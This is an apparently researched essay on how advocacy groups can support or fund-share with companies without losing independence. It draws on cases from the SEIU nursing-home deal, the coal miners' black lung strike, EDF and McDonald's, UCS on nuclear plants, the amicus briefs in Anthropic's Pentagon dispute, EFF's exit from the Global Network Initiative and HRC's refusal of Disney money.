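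An SEIU branch in Washington State signed a similar agreement in late 2005, and its leaders there did defend the idea in public. The Seattle Times obtained a draft for *Union, nursing home alliance team up* (2007), in which the union promised not to pressure managers through "voluntary adverse reporting" to regulators. The branch's spokesman, Adam Glickman, said this ruled out only the organising tactic of publicising an employer's past violations to win concessions, and that the union would never discourage members from reporting violations. The Washington wording can be read that way, but the California clause, as Matt Smith describes it, covered voluntary reports made for any reason. Even in Washington, a nursing aide deciding whether to call an inspector would have had to guess which reading the employer would accept.

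### What the union said it gained

SEIU's leaders thought that decades of strikes and bruising organising fights had done little for nursing homes or the people who worked in them. Glickman told The Seattle Times that forming a union does workers little good if the home has no money to bargain over. The union won raises of 6% to 13.4% in the ten Washington homes it organised under the agreement, while pay in the state's other nursing homes rose by an average of 3.1%.

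In an April 2007 press release, which a blog later reposted as SEIU's *Correction* (2012), the union said that more than 13,700 California nursing home workers had joined it. It said that over 6,300 of them won raises of $2.50 an hour, help with health insurance costs and a training fund in 2006, and it credited AB 1629 for the money. The release does not give the number of members who joined through the agreement with the owners. Labor Notes puts that number at just over 3,000, and a union report that Matt Smith obtained counted 42 homes.

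UHW was less impressed and calculated that homes under the agreement received an extra $119 million from Medi-Cal in 2006–07 and would spend only $21 million of it on staff. These figures are consistent with SEIU's. A raise of $2.50 an hour costs about $5,200 a year for a full-time worker, or roughly $16 million if all 3,000 workers who joined through the deal received it, which is within the $21 million. Workers may well have had a real raise while most of the new money went elsewhere. SEIU said some of it paid for buildings and equipment, but UHW thought far too much became profit.

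The union also had a safety argument. Its press release announced a study of California nursing homes whose lead author, James Swan, said that giving workers a voice appeared to improve the reporting of problems and, where the union was strong, might also reduce serious violations. A later paper from George Washington University, *Unionized Nursing Homes Experienced Lower COVID-19 Resident Mortality*, estimates that unions in every American nursing home could have prevented as many as 8,000 residents' deaths over ten months of the pandemic. If unions make homes safer, spreading them to more homes might protect residents even when the contracts are poor.

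The benefit Swan found seems to come partly from workers reporting problems, which the template contracts restricted, and this weakens this defence. The COVID-19 study compared homes with and without a union, so it can't show whether a union bound by a gag clause helps.

### How members ended the agreement

Groups that represent patients noticed the alliance first. Labor Notes' *Deserting the Sick and Elderly, Some Unions Join Employers* (2004) reports that AARP, which speaks for older Americans, the Alzheimer's Association and California Advocates for Nursing Home Reform were furious about SEIU's lobbying. The last group's director, Pat McGinnis, had worked with the union for 20 years and stood on its picket lines, but now said she would always support the workers and never again trust the union's lobbyists. An SEIU spokesperson replied that the funding bill gave nursing homes incentives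 to raise pay and staffing. After SF Weekly wrote about the alliance that summer, union members also complained, and SEIU suspended its push to limit lawsuits.

In September 2005 UHW's president, Sal Rosselli, objected in a memo to the union's headquarters: "We cannot sacrifice principles such as adequate consumer protection for organizing rights." The memo is quoted in *Nursing Home Lobbyist Quits After He Predicts SEIU Powerplay*, Consumer Watchdog's copy of a later SF Weekly column. UHW was one of two branches that had joined the original deal, so it knew the terms and could ask the workers what they thought of them. Its internal report, *Lessons Learned*, reported that new members often said "the boss brought us the union", and warned that the contracts might create something close to a company union, one that the employer controls.

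The agreement was due to expire at the end of 2006, and talks on extending it ran into the following spring. UHW complained that national officers kept its nursing home members and elected representatives out of the talks. On 11 April 2007, the day SEIU announced Swan's study, SF Weekly published Matt Smith's article and a consumer group posted the leaked agreements online with a statement, *Internal Documents Show How Andy Stern And SEIU Sold Out* (2007). (Andy Stern was SEIU's national president.) UHW then began a petition for a say in the talks. It wanted any future deal to protect members' right to speak up for the people in their care. More than 20,000 people signed within weeks, and on 31 May SEIU ended the partnership.

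UHW's next agreements came closer than anything else in this history to cooperation with employers that left safety reporting intact. In 2008 the union bargained with nursing homes again, this time with pickets and strike notices. Schafer, in *The NUHW Revolt*, a sympathetic account by a union organiser, says that the new contracts set up patient care committees and that owners agreed to let the union organise up to 29 more homes. Consumer Watchdog says that UHW's contracts also protected workers who exposed poor care. Both sources took UHW's side, and neither counts workers' reports. Still, the contracts suggest that the union could have won access to more homes without giving up the right to report.

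Jerome Brown, who had led a large SEIU branch in New England, argued that unions and employers can cooperate well only after a period of open conflict has made the union strong. In the California deal, SEIU instead offered cooperation at the start, to gain access to the homes. It had little to bargain with except its influence in the legislature and its willingness to stay silent.

The rebels suffered heavily for their success. Stern announced in March 2008 that SEIU was preparing to take over UHW. Dave Regan, an ally of Stern's on the union's executive board, had already accused Rosselli of weakening the union's members by criticising its deals in public. SEIU (2009) gave an organisational reason for moving long-term care workers out of UHW, saying that having three branches had left them divided. It then removed UHW's elected leaders, who founded a rival, the National Union of Healthcare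 Workers. NUHW (2009) lists Eloise Reese-Burns, a nursing assistant, among its first recruits. Two years earlier, SEIU had quoted her in its press release as proof that union members could speak up for patients.

AB 1629 outlasted the deal and was still setting nursing home payments when California Advocates for Nursing Home Reform attacked it in *Bad Deal, Bad Care*, ahead of the law's planned expiry in July 2020. The revolt freed the union to campaign on staffing again, but 13 years later the owners still had the funding system the union had helped them win.

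### The Mine Workers and the coal operators

Coal miners and mine owners had fought each other with guns in the 1920s, but by the 1950s they shared an adversary in oil and natural gas. Coal's share of the American fuel market had fallen from 70% in 1926 to under 30%, according to an opponent of the coal industry's policies in Broadcasting Telecasting (1959). In 1959 the United Mine Workers joined the coal companies in a lobbying group, the National Coal Policy Conference. Time reported that the group's president, Joseph Moody, had earlier negotiated against the union's leader, John L. Lewis, as head of the Southern Coal Producers. The West Virginia and Regional History Center's *UMWA Correspondence* (1963) includes the statement Lewis made at the conference in April 1963.

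The coal industry wanted a national fuels policy and limits on imports of residual fuel oil, a heavy oil that competes with coal. Its supporters said that imports were destroying miners' jobs. A witness for the Oil Users Association disputed this in June 1961, in testimony preserved by EPRINC (1961). The witness accepted that the workforce had shrunk from nearly 442,000 in 1948 to about 174,000, but said that imports had played a negligible part and that limiting them would mainly raise some coal companies' profits. The witness spoke for coal's competitors and had an interest in saying so, but the union's critics also blame something other than oil for many of the lost jobs.

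In *Digging Our Own Graves*, Barbara Ellen Smith (2020) blames the understanding that Lewis's union reached with the larger coal companies after the Second World War. The union let them mechanise freely, which put many miners out of work. The new continuous mining machines also put more dust in the air underground, which causes the lung disease miners call black lung. According to a Jacobin article, union leaders accepted this because they thought coal had to stay cheap to survive. They also had money at stake, because the companies paid for the miners' pension plan and, according to an article on the history site Bunk, this funding depended on the union's ability to limit strikes.

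On 20 November 1968 an explosion at the Consol No. 9 mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Earlier explosions there had killed 16 men in 1954 and four in 1965, according to a contemporary report in the archive of the West Virginia Division of Culture and History. Tony Boyle, the union's president since 1963, travelled to the mine and told reporters that coal mining always carried a risk of explosion. He said of the mine's owner, Consolidation Coal, "This happens to be one of the better companies", and praised its cooperation with the union and its approach to safety. Nobody yet knew the cause of the explosion, and *Mine Disaster*, from the federal mine safety agency MSHA, says that nobody ever found it. e-WV, an encyclopedia of West Virginia, says that Boyle's words infuriated miners.

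### The black lung strike

The disaster drew national attention to a campaign against black lung that I. E. Buff, a heart specialist, was already running. According to Nyden's *Rank-and-File Rebellions in the Coalfields, 1964-80*, Boyle stayed away from a rally in January 1969 where thousands of miners and their families called for a state law to control dust and compensate victims. Three days later the president of the union's district in Charleston ordered local branches not to give money to the Black Lung Association, a group of miners and supporters, and warned that anyone who joined it could lose their union membership.

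On 18 February a miner at the East Gulf mine poured the water out of his lunch pail, a traditional signal to stop work, and the whole shift walked out. By 5 March 40,000 of West Virginia's 43,000 miners were on strike, illegally and without the union's approval. The legislature passed a strong bill on the last day of its session, and miners stayed out until the governor signed it on 12 March. In December, Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, partly because it feared a larger strike.

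The union had done some work on black lung, though. In *The United Mine Workers of America and the recognition of occupational respiratory diseases*, Derickson (1991) found that the fund that paid miners' pensions and medical bills had spread research on the disease throughout the 1950s and 1960s. Its staff also pressed public health officials to find out how common the disease was. In an interview for *Lorin Kerr* (Derickson, 1990), Kerr, one of the fund's doctors, described bringing in British experts to teach American physicians how to recognise it. He also recalled asking Boyle to have one of them testify to Congress in 1969, and the expert came.

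So the union was more silent on some subjects than on others. Its doctors could describe the disease to other doctors even though the industry financed their fund. Union leaders were far more reluctant to blame particular companies or to support members who wanted to strike over dust. The doctors' work helped prepare the 1969 law, as Derickson argues, but it took a strike to make politicians act.

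Boyle held office until 1972. Joseph "Jock" Yablonski, a senior union official, ran against him in 1969 and lost an election that Nyden says Boyle stole. That December, gunmen murdered Yablonski, his wife and their daughter, and Boyle later went to prison for hiring the killers. A federal judge overturned the result and ordered a new election supervised by the Department of Labor. Arnold Miller, a disabled miner who had led the Black Lung Association, won the new election with 55.5% of the vote.

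### Written gags and unwritten loyalty

The nursing home clause was a more thorough restraint than anything Boyle had, because it bound every worker under the contract, including those who wanted to speak. When Boyle and his district officers discouraged criticism, Kerr could still lecture on black lung and miners could still organise, although some risked expulsion. A nursing home worker who called a journalist about short staffing would have put the union in breach of contract.

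But a written gag is also easier to prove. Once the agreements leaked, SEIU could dispute what the clause meant but not that it existed, and UHW could name the terms it wanted removed. The agreement also had an end date, so the two sides had to negotiate again, which gave critics a chance to object. Unwritten loyalty gives critics no text to cite and no renewal date at which to object. Boyle could dismiss his critics by complaining of "reckless journalism", and ExplorePAHistory's *W.A. "Tony" Boyle, president of the United Mine Workers of America* records a press conference at which he did. An unscripted remark he made after 78 deaths revealed his loyalty.

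An advocacy group can therefore check its contracts for gag clauses and still miss this kind of loyalty. A member or donor who suspects such loyalty has to look at what the group has stopped saying, which is harder than reading a contract.

### Was member revolt the safeguard?

The timing supports the idea. SEIU kept the partnership through three years of complaints from patients' groups, then dropped it days after UHW's campaign began. In West Virginia, Buff had spoken about black lung for months with little effect, but the legislature passed a strong law within three weeks of the first walkout. In both cases, members could withhold something that the leaders or politicians needed.

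However, others raised the alarm before members did. Patients' groups and a newspaper exposed the nursing home alliance in 2004, and their complaints stopped the lobbying on lawsuits well before the petition. Doctors explained to miners what the dust was doing to them. Members also needed help to succeed. UHW had staff who could survey workers and write reports, and the miners could not remove Boyle until a court took control of the election away from him.

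Member revolt did not protect anyone for long, either. After Miller's victory, the group that had organised his campaign disbanded because many miners thought they no longer needed it. Within two years he was negotiating a contract behind closed doors, as Boyle had, and 44% of members voted against it. At SEIU, the national leaders won control of UHW in 2009, and in 2014 the branch signed a new partnership with California's hospitals. The Hospital Association of Southern California's *Historic Agreement with SEIU-UHW* (2014) celebrates the partnership. Member revolt worked as a last resort, after outsiders had found the problem and residents and miners had suffered from it for years.

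Most research and advocacy groups lack even that last resort, because their supporters usually can't elect the director or withhold labour from the company. They also don't see the workplace every day as a union does, and even labour groups that monitor factories from outside have trouble making up for that. An AI company's employees are the people most likely to see it cut corners, but they don't belong to the groups that scrutinise it. If the director of such a group decides to say nothing about Anthropic's weaker safety policy, staff who disagree can argue, resign or go to a journalist, but they can't call a vote.

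## Decide what the support covers, and when it ends

United Healthcare Workers-West could attack the nursing home deal because the gag clause was in writing. A group that backs a company can also protect itself in writing, by publishing the limits of its support before anyone has a reason to stretch them. In a good statement, the group names the issue it supports the company on, disclaims support for anything else, reserves the right to publish what it finds, bars the company from using the group's name, and specifies what would end the support.

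When the support ends is the easiest part to leave out, because it is awkward to plan for a disagreement with a new ally. Brendan May, who chaired the British arm of the Rainforest Alliance, an environmental certification group, wrote that "we don't hear enough stories about NGOs walking away". He argued that a group must be free to walk away from a company at any point and should publish its criteria for doing so.

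### The Environmental Defense Fund and McDonald's

In August 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, and McDonald's set up a task force on the chain's waste. A McDonald's witness described its work in McSpotlight's *Day 008* (1994), a transcript from a libel case the company brought in London against two activists. Four people from McDonald's and three from the Fund worked on the task force almost full time for six months. They examined restaurants, distribution centres and suppliers, and recommended ways to cut solid waste. Their remit did not include the company's food, wages or beef suppliers.

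The Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages* reported the main terms that November. McDonald's would pay the Fund nothing, so the Fund had no fee to lose by disagreeing. McDonald's could not use the Fund's name for promotion, which ruled out the kind of endorsement that silenced Pollution Probe. Neither side had promised to sign a joint report, so the Fund could keep its name off conclusions it disliked. McDonald's did not have to follow the task force's advice. "We didn't turn the management of this company over to a task force", said Shelby Yastrow, the senior vice president in charge of environmental affairs. This also meant that the Fund did not have to answer for whatever McDonald's decided.

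The newspaper's list of terms includes no condition for walking out. A short project with a defined task gave both sides an early chance to stop, but they carried on. Two decades later, the Environmental Defense Fund (2010) still described the partnership as ongoing.

The terms were soon tested, when McDonald's told the Fund in late October 1990 that it planned to expand the recycling of its polystyrene foam boxes to every restaurant. The Fund argued against its partner's plan in calls and meetings over several days. Paper wrapping would take up 90% less space, and 60% of the packages left the restaurant with the customer, so McDonald's could not have collected them for recycling. On 1 November the company announced that it would stop using foam for products that accounted for three quarters of its foam containers.

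The later results look substantial. For the tenth anniversary, the Environmental Defense Fund said that the partnership had eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging, recycled more than a million tons of cardboard and cut restaurant waste by 30%. The packaging reduction works out to a little over a ton a year for each of McDonald's 12,500 American restaurants. These are the partners' own figures, and they include any reductions McDonald's would have made anyway because lighter packaging costs less.

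Other campaigners resented the Fund's share of the credit. Brian Lipsett, an analyst at a group that helped communities fight hazardous waste, said in a statement for the activists in the libel case (McSpotlight, *Brian Lipsett*) that hundreds of local, student and church groups had won the fight over foam. He complained that the media had ignored them and that the Fund's director, Fred Krupp, was "all too willing to take the credit". The company's explanation partly supports him. Ed Rensi, who ran McDonald's in the United States, said that some studies found foam environmentally sound but that customers "just don't feel good about it". Years of campaigning had helped to create that feeling. But foam's unpopularity does not explain why McDonald's chose paper over recycling, a choice Yastrow credited to the Fund's arguments. The campaigners seem to have made foam hard for McDonald's to keep,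 and the Fund then showed the company what to do instead.

The ban on promotional use did not clearly stop McDonald's from using the Fund's praise in court. The two sides published a joint report in April 1991, though they had not promised to. Three years later, in a case against other critics of the company, McDonald's barrister went through the report in court, remarked on its favourable tone, and asked who had written it. "We both wrote it", the company's witness replied, according to the McSpotlight transcript. The barrister also had a passage read out about the "several protections" that kept the parties independent. That independence made the Fund's praise more valuable to McDonald's. A group that wants to avoid having its praise used this way should publish its own report, or at least a separate statement of what it did not examine.

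### Support that depends on a safety rating

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American science advocacy group, has criticised the nuclear industry's safety record since the 1970s. By 2018 the two had a common adversary in fossil fuels. Cheap natural gas was making nuclear plants unprofitable, and UCS's *The Nuclear Power Dilemma* (2018) found that more than a third of them were losing money or already due to close. If these closed, mostly gas and coal would replace them, which could raise the power industry's carbon emissions by 4 to 6%. UCS therefore accepted that governments might help some plants stay open, on conditions.

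UCS's safety condition relied on ratings from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC places each plant in a column of a table called the Action Matrix, from Column 1, which brings only routine oversight, to Column 5, "Unacceptable Performance". In *7 Things People Got Wrong with our Recent 'Nuclear Power Dilemma' Report*, Clemmer (2018) wrote that reactors must "meet or exceed the highest safety standards" under this process to be eligible for any policy or financial support. In practice that means Column 1. Clemmer also wrote that UCS "could no longer support this recommendation" if the NRC weakened these standards, as the industry wanted.

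UCS set four other conditions. Owners had to open their books to prove they needed the money, and the aid had to be temporary and adjustable. States had to strengthen their standards for renewable energy and efficiency at the same time, and plan for the workers and towns that would suffer when the plants eventually closed. In *Why We're Taking a Hard Look at Nuclear Power Plant Closures*, UCS president Kimmell (2018) also said the group would never support aid for nuclear plants that also subsidised fossil fuels, an approach the Trump administration was then reportedly considering.

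UCS immediately applied the conditions to named companies. On the day the report came out, Deyette (2018) found in *Even in a Carbon-Constrained World, FirstEnergy's Nuclear Bailout Proposal in Ohio* that the plan from FirstEnergy, a plant owner, met none of the five. Union of Concerned Scientists' *More Than One-Third of Nation's Nuclear Plants at Risk of Early Closure* (2018) named two plants that could not qualify until they fixed their safety problems: Davis-Besse, owned by FirstEnergy, and Grand Gulf, in Mississippi. It also noted that the Clinton plant in Illinois had fallen short of NRC standards earlier that year. This was awkward for UCS, which had taken part in the negotiations that led to Clinton's subsidy.

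The following May, both of FirstEnergy's Ohio plants were meeting the NRC's standards, but UCS still opposed a new bill to subsidise them. Clemmer (2019), in *5 Reasons Why HB 6, Ohio's Nuclear Plant Subsidy Proposal*, objected that the bill did not require the plants to keep meeting those standards and would gut the state's renewable energy rules. UCS could therefore oppose a subsidy for one company without abandoning its general position, which a group that had simply come out in favour of nuclear power would have found harder.

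The weakness was the rating itself. UCS called it "a floor, not a ceiling", but a plant could meet the condition and still be close to disaster. In *Union of Concerned Scientists ignores its earlier report*, written for the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, Gunter (2018) recalled that Davis-Besse had held the top rating while leaking coolant ate through more than six inches of steel in the lid of its reactor vessel. Workers found the hole by accident in February 2002, when only a thin steel liner was holding back the pressure. UCS itself did not trust the regulator. It had criticised the NRC's safety culture in 2017, and Clemmer answered "Emphatically no" when asked whether UCS now thought the NRC was an effective watchdog.

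The regulator could also change how it rates plants. The industry had long wanted to merge the top two columns, which would have put nearly every reactor in the highest category. The NRC has kept the columns apart but changed what counts towards them. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, a problem of low to moderate significance no longer affects a plant's rating if the owner found it, a change meant to encourage owners to look for problems. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that a vote on 25 March 2026, together with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that many of the inspections it is cutting found little.

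Whatever the merits of that argument, a plant can now keep the top rating more easily than it could in 2018, and inspectors have less time to find a reason to remove it. On a plain reading, this is what Clemmer said would end UCS's support. In April UCS criticised the NRC for phasing out the mock terrorist attacks it runs at nuclear plants, and blamed the industry's main trade association for seeking the change. But its statement, *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), does not say whether the 2018 recommendation still stands. UCS still criticised the industry after eight years of conditional support, but the exit condition had less effect because it didn't specify who would decide when the NRC had weakened its standards.

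### What the briefs for Anthropic defended

A lawsuit makes it easier to limit support because the court has a narrow question to answer. In March 2026 Judge Lin had to decide whether to suspend the supply-chain-risk designation, and people could argue about that without judging whether Anthropic is a responsible company. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*, reviewed the main briefs before the hearing.

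| Who filed | What the brief defended | What it said about Anthropic itself |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly two dozen former senior military officers and officials | Lawful use of national security powers | It had "displeased the leadership" |
| American Federation of Government Employees, a union | Freedom from political retaliation | It was one of many targets, along with unions, law firms and universities |
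| Free speech groups, including FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute | The First Amendment | Its choices about what Claude says are protected speech |
| Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor | The limits that Congress put on the designation | It bore no resemblance to the saboteurs the law was written for |
| Nearly 50 employees of OpenAI and Google, as individuals | The two limits, and open debate about AI | Its technical concerns are legitimate |
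| Catholic theologians and ethicists | The two limits, on grounds of Catholic teaching | It took a "principled ethical stance" |
| Microsoft and ACT, a software trade group | Predictable rules for firms that sell to the government | Microsoft thought it could still reach a settlement |
| Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups | Protection of civilians in war; they supported neither side | It and the Pentagon were "already jointly committing war crimes" |

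None of the arguments that Lima-Strong and Hendrix describe addresses the dangers of Anthropic's models or its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company had weakened four weeks earlier. Even the harshest brief, from the groups that backed neither side, was about the use of Claude in war. The omission is reasonable, because the court didn't need to hear about the policy. But a long list of distinguished supporters can easily look like a general endorsement of the company unless they word their support carefully.

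The brief from OpenAI and Google staff is the best model for a safety group. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes its central passage, in which the signatories call the technical concerns behind the company's limits "legitimate and widely recognized" without endorsing the company itself. They then say there are "various ways to establish these guardrails", and agree only that "these guardrails must be in place". Someone who wants Congress to ban autonomous weapons and thinks no company should set the limits could sign that statement.

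One way to test a draft is to replace the company's name with that of a company the group distrusts and check whether the statement still holds. The former officers objected to "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership", which would apply equally to a firm with a terrible safety record. The theologians' brief fails the test because they wrote that they "applaud Anthropic for its principled ethical stance on AI use by the Department". The phrase "on AI use by the Department" limits the praise to one subject, but "principled" is a judgement of the company's motives, and Anthropic could quote it in other arguments.

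A group also has to consider how else a legal argument it supports could be used. The free speech groups argued that requiring Claude to express ideas Anthropic rejects would be "classic compelled speech". If courts accept that, an AI company could use the same argument against a safety law, such as one requiring its model to warn users about certain dangers. The free speech groups may be content with that result. A safety group that wants such laws would do better to support Rozenshtein's argument, which depends only on what Congress meant by a supply chain risk and leaves lawmakers free to regulate AI companies in other ways.

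Access Now and its partners avoided appearing to endorse either party by supporting neither. They told the court that the Pentagon's use of Claude was illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether targets were lawful. A group can take this approach if it mainly objects to something both sides are doing. It is less useful to advocates who want Anthropic to win, since a brief that accuses the company of war crimes does little to help its case.

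### Leaving when the ally cannot speak freely

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that joined the free speech brief, once worked much more closely with technology companies. In 2008 it helped found the Global Network Initiative, in which internet companies, human rights groups, investors and academics agreed on principles for protecting users. The companies had good reason to join, because Yahoo had given the Chinese government data that led to the conviction of the journalist Shi Tao, and Google was censoring its search engine in China. Members discussed such problems in confidence, issued joint statements, and had outside assessors examine how companies including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo treated privacy and free expression.

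EFF resigned on 10 October 2013, after leaked documents revealed the scale of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In its letter, EFF (2013) said that secret orders prevented the companies from telling other members what the government had made them do. It did not accuse the companies of breaking their promises, but it could not endorse joint statements that relied on what they said about their own security. It also did not believe that audits, "no matter how independent", would find weaknesses that a government had created in secret.

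Like EFF, the companies disliked the secrecy, and the Initiative had asked the government to let them disclose more. But even an honest company that shares its critics' view of the government can still be unable to tell them what they need to know. If EFF had stayed, it would have been vouching for things it could not check.

EFF left without ending all cooperation. It said it would stay out until there were serious reforms of US surveillance, but would keep talking to companies directly and share what it knew "under our own name, with our own provisos". In a press release, it also said it supported the groups that chose to remain. Its letter credited the Initiative with real progress, such as the reports that many companies now publish on government demands for data. This made it hard to portray the resignation as an attack on the companies or as help for the government. There is less evidence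 that leaving put pressure on the Initiative, which carried on. Labowitz and Posner (2016) announced the resignation of a second member, New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights, in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*.

Anthropic's supporters face a similar problem. The company could not see how the military used Claude, so it could not tell them whether the Pentagon was respecting the company's two limits. A group can defend the limits as good policy, but it should not tell the public that they work.

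### A specimen clause

The following text is an illustration, written for a safety group that supports Anthropic on the two limits. No organisation has adopted it.

> The group supports Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision, and endorses nothing else the company does. It will keep investigating Anthropic's safety policies, models and other military work, and will publish what it finds without asking the company's permission. The group asks Anthropic not to use the group's name in advertising, fundraising or lobbying, and will publicly correct any such use. This support ends on 30 June 2027 unless the board renews it. It ends sooner if Anthropic gives up either limit as it stood on 26 February 2026, or settles with the government on terms the group cannot read. The director will announce that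 the support has ended, and explain why, within 14 days of its ending.

The conditions for ending support have to match what the group supports. This group supports the limits, so its support ends if Anthropic abandons them. A group that objects only to government retaliation would need different terms, because punishing a company for its speech is wrong whether or not the company later changes its mind. The condition about a secret settlement addresses the problem that made EFF leave the Initiative. That problem could easily arise here, since Emil Michael thought the two sides were "very close" in March and Microsoft urged them to settle.

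Even when a clause is carefully written, people may repeat the support and forget the conditions. When UCS published its report on nuclear plants, the industry group Nuclear Matters welcomed it as "another critical analysis proving the need to properly value nuclear power". Eight days after publication, UCS had to correct seven misreadings by the industry, the media and others. The specimen therefore puts the disclaimer in the same sentence as the support, though a press officer can still quote only the supportive half.

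The request about the group's name is also weak. McDonald's had signed an agreement with the Fund, but Anthropic would not be a party to a statement that a group publishes, and anyone may quote a public document. If the group plans to work with the company, it can put the restriction in a contract. Otherwise it can only complain, which will work better if it does so promptly every time.

A condition can also lose its meaning if it depends on a standard that the ally controls. UCS had this problem with a regulator's ratings, and a company's own policy is even easier to change. Suppose a group had promised in January 2026 to support Anthropic "as long as it follows its Responsible Scaling Policy". By July, the policy no longer contained the commitment to stop training, so Anthropic could have met the group's condition without keeping that commitment. The specimen therefore refers to the two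 limits as they stood on a particular day.

Ending the support may be hardest while the government is attacking the company. An expiry date makes this a little easier, because the board has to vote to continue and anyone with doubts can raise them without having to organise opposition. But if the board fears the government, it will probably renew the support.

The clause also leaves the group free to investigate Anthropic but doesn't require it to. A director can sign it in good faith and never commission a report. A group that is serious about the clause's second sentence should add the date of its next assessment of the company and the name of the person who will write it.

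## Keep the ally's money away from the people who judge it

The specimen clause commits a group to keep investigating Anthropic but doesn't specify who will pay for the work. By late 2026, many of the most likely donors owned Anthropic shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company went public in November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, roughly four times its February valuation. Its founders and about half its staff have promised stock to charity. A safety group that takes no money from Anthropic itself can therefore still have a budget that depends on the company's share price.

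### Five kinds of firewall

The strictest rule is to refuse a company's money. The company then has no grant to withdraw when it dislikes a report, but the group gives up the whole sum. The rule works only if the group defines "the company's money" broadly enough. Most of the Chesapeake gifts to the Sierra Club came from Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive, so a ban on corporate donations alone would have allowed them. The rule the club adopted in 2010 also covered executives.

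A cap lets a group take the money up to a fixed share of its budget. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, once had such a rule. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising post that METR was open to gifts from AI companies' employees if these made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. A cap is meant to let the group survive if the donors leave, but few organisations could easily survive losing nearly half their income. A cap of 10% would protect a group better, but the group would have to turn money away in the years when lab staff had most to give.

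Donors can also pay into a pool and let an independent body choose the recipients. Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder of AI safety work, runs funds like this for people who give more than $250,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026). A donor who dislikes a report can't easily punish the group that wrote it, because someone else decides on the grants. But this gives the people who run the pool a lot of power. Coefficient has admitted that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's funding, and has urged other funders to correct its blind spots.

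A pool also has to be independent of the company. Coefficient's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Such a body needs at least a policy for disclosing and resolving conflicts of interest in its grantmaking, like the one Coefficient published under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy.

Some groups could instead accept the money but separate the staff who raise it from those who rate companies. Newspapers traditionally keep reporters away from the staff who sell advertising, and a watchdog can likewise bar anyone who rates a company from asking its shareholders for donations. Analysts then don't have to offend donors they have recently met. But many small groups don't have enough staff to do this, and it doesn't help with the director, who usually both approves the reports and meets the donors.

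Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. It leaves the donor's influence in place, but readers learn who paid and can allow for that influence. Transformer disclosed in its article on Anthropic's donors that Coefficient was its primary funder. After publication it added that Longview Philanthropy, which the article named as a likely recipient of Anthropic money, had donated to Transformer's publisher. Even a careful publication can miss a connection like that. Disclosures also appear only in what a group publishes, so readers can't learn from them about a report the group decided not to write.

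### The Human Rights Campaign and Disney

In March 2022 the Human Rights Campaign (HRC), the largest LGBTQ rights organisation in the United States, refused money from Disney and said what would change its mind. Florida's legislature had just passed a bill restricting how schools discuss sexual orientation and gender identity, which opponents called the "Don't Say Gay" bill. Disney, one of the state's largest employers, had angered many of its employees by staying silent while the bill went through.

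On 9 March Disney's chief executive, Bob Chapek, told shareholders the company had opposed the bill from the start but had expected to achieve more by talking to lawmakers privately. In HRC's announcement, *Human Rights Campaign Refuses Money from Disney Until Meaningful Action is Taken*, Bibi called this Disney's first public statement against the bill. Chapek also said Disney had signed HRC's statement opposing such bills, and he pledged $5 million to groups that protect LGBTQ rights, including HRC.

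HRC turned the money down within hours. Its interim president, Joni Madison, said HRC would not accept it until Disney worked with advocates to stop such bills from becoming law, and to repeal any that did. Disney told the New York Times that it was "surprised and disappointed", according to HuffPost. HRC had reason to be cautious, because a count by the news site Popular Information, cited by NPR (2022), found that Disney had given $197,162 over two years to Florida legislators who voted for the bill. If HRC had accepted the pledge, Disney could have presented the matter as closed.

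Disney went further on 28 March, after Governor Ron DeSantis signed the bill, and announced that it would work to get the law repealed or struck down, as Fortune (2022) reports. This was close to what HRC had demanded. The refusal may have helped, but Disney's employees had also been protesting, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

Florida's retaliation began only after that. On 19 April DeSantis asked legislators to consider ending the special district through which Disney governs the land around its Florida resort. FactCheck.org's *DeSantis vs. Disney Q&A* (2022) records that he signed a law abolishing it later that month. HRC had refused the pledge about six weeks before DeSantis's request, when its ally was embarrassed but not yet facing retaliation. The refusal therefore doesn't show what HRC would have done with the same offer from a company under attack.

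During the retaliation, HRC sided with Disney against the governor. *Human Rights Campaign Responds to Governor DeSantis Revoking Disney's Tax-Exempt Status*, a statement Bibi issued for HRC, quotes Madison accusing DeSantis of "wielding the power of the state to punish businesses". The headline was wrong about the law, which abolished Disney's special district. Madison's objection would apply equally to a company that HRC disliked. And because HRC had turned down Disney's $5 million pledge, DeSantis could not say that the money had paid for HRC's support. But critical oversight would also have required HRC to keep pressing Disney about its political donations while the governor was attacking the company, and one statement can't show whether it did.

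### How Anthropic's shares reach safety groups

HRC could see where the $5 million came from. An AI safety group may find it much harder to tell whether its money comes from Anthropic, because money from the company's shares can reach the group by several routes.

Anthropic gives money directly. According to Canelakes, the filing for its share sale shows that it put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into an arm called the Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so a group that refuses company money should also refuse the fund's grants. The company has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, the campaign group for AI safeguards, twice what it had given by February.

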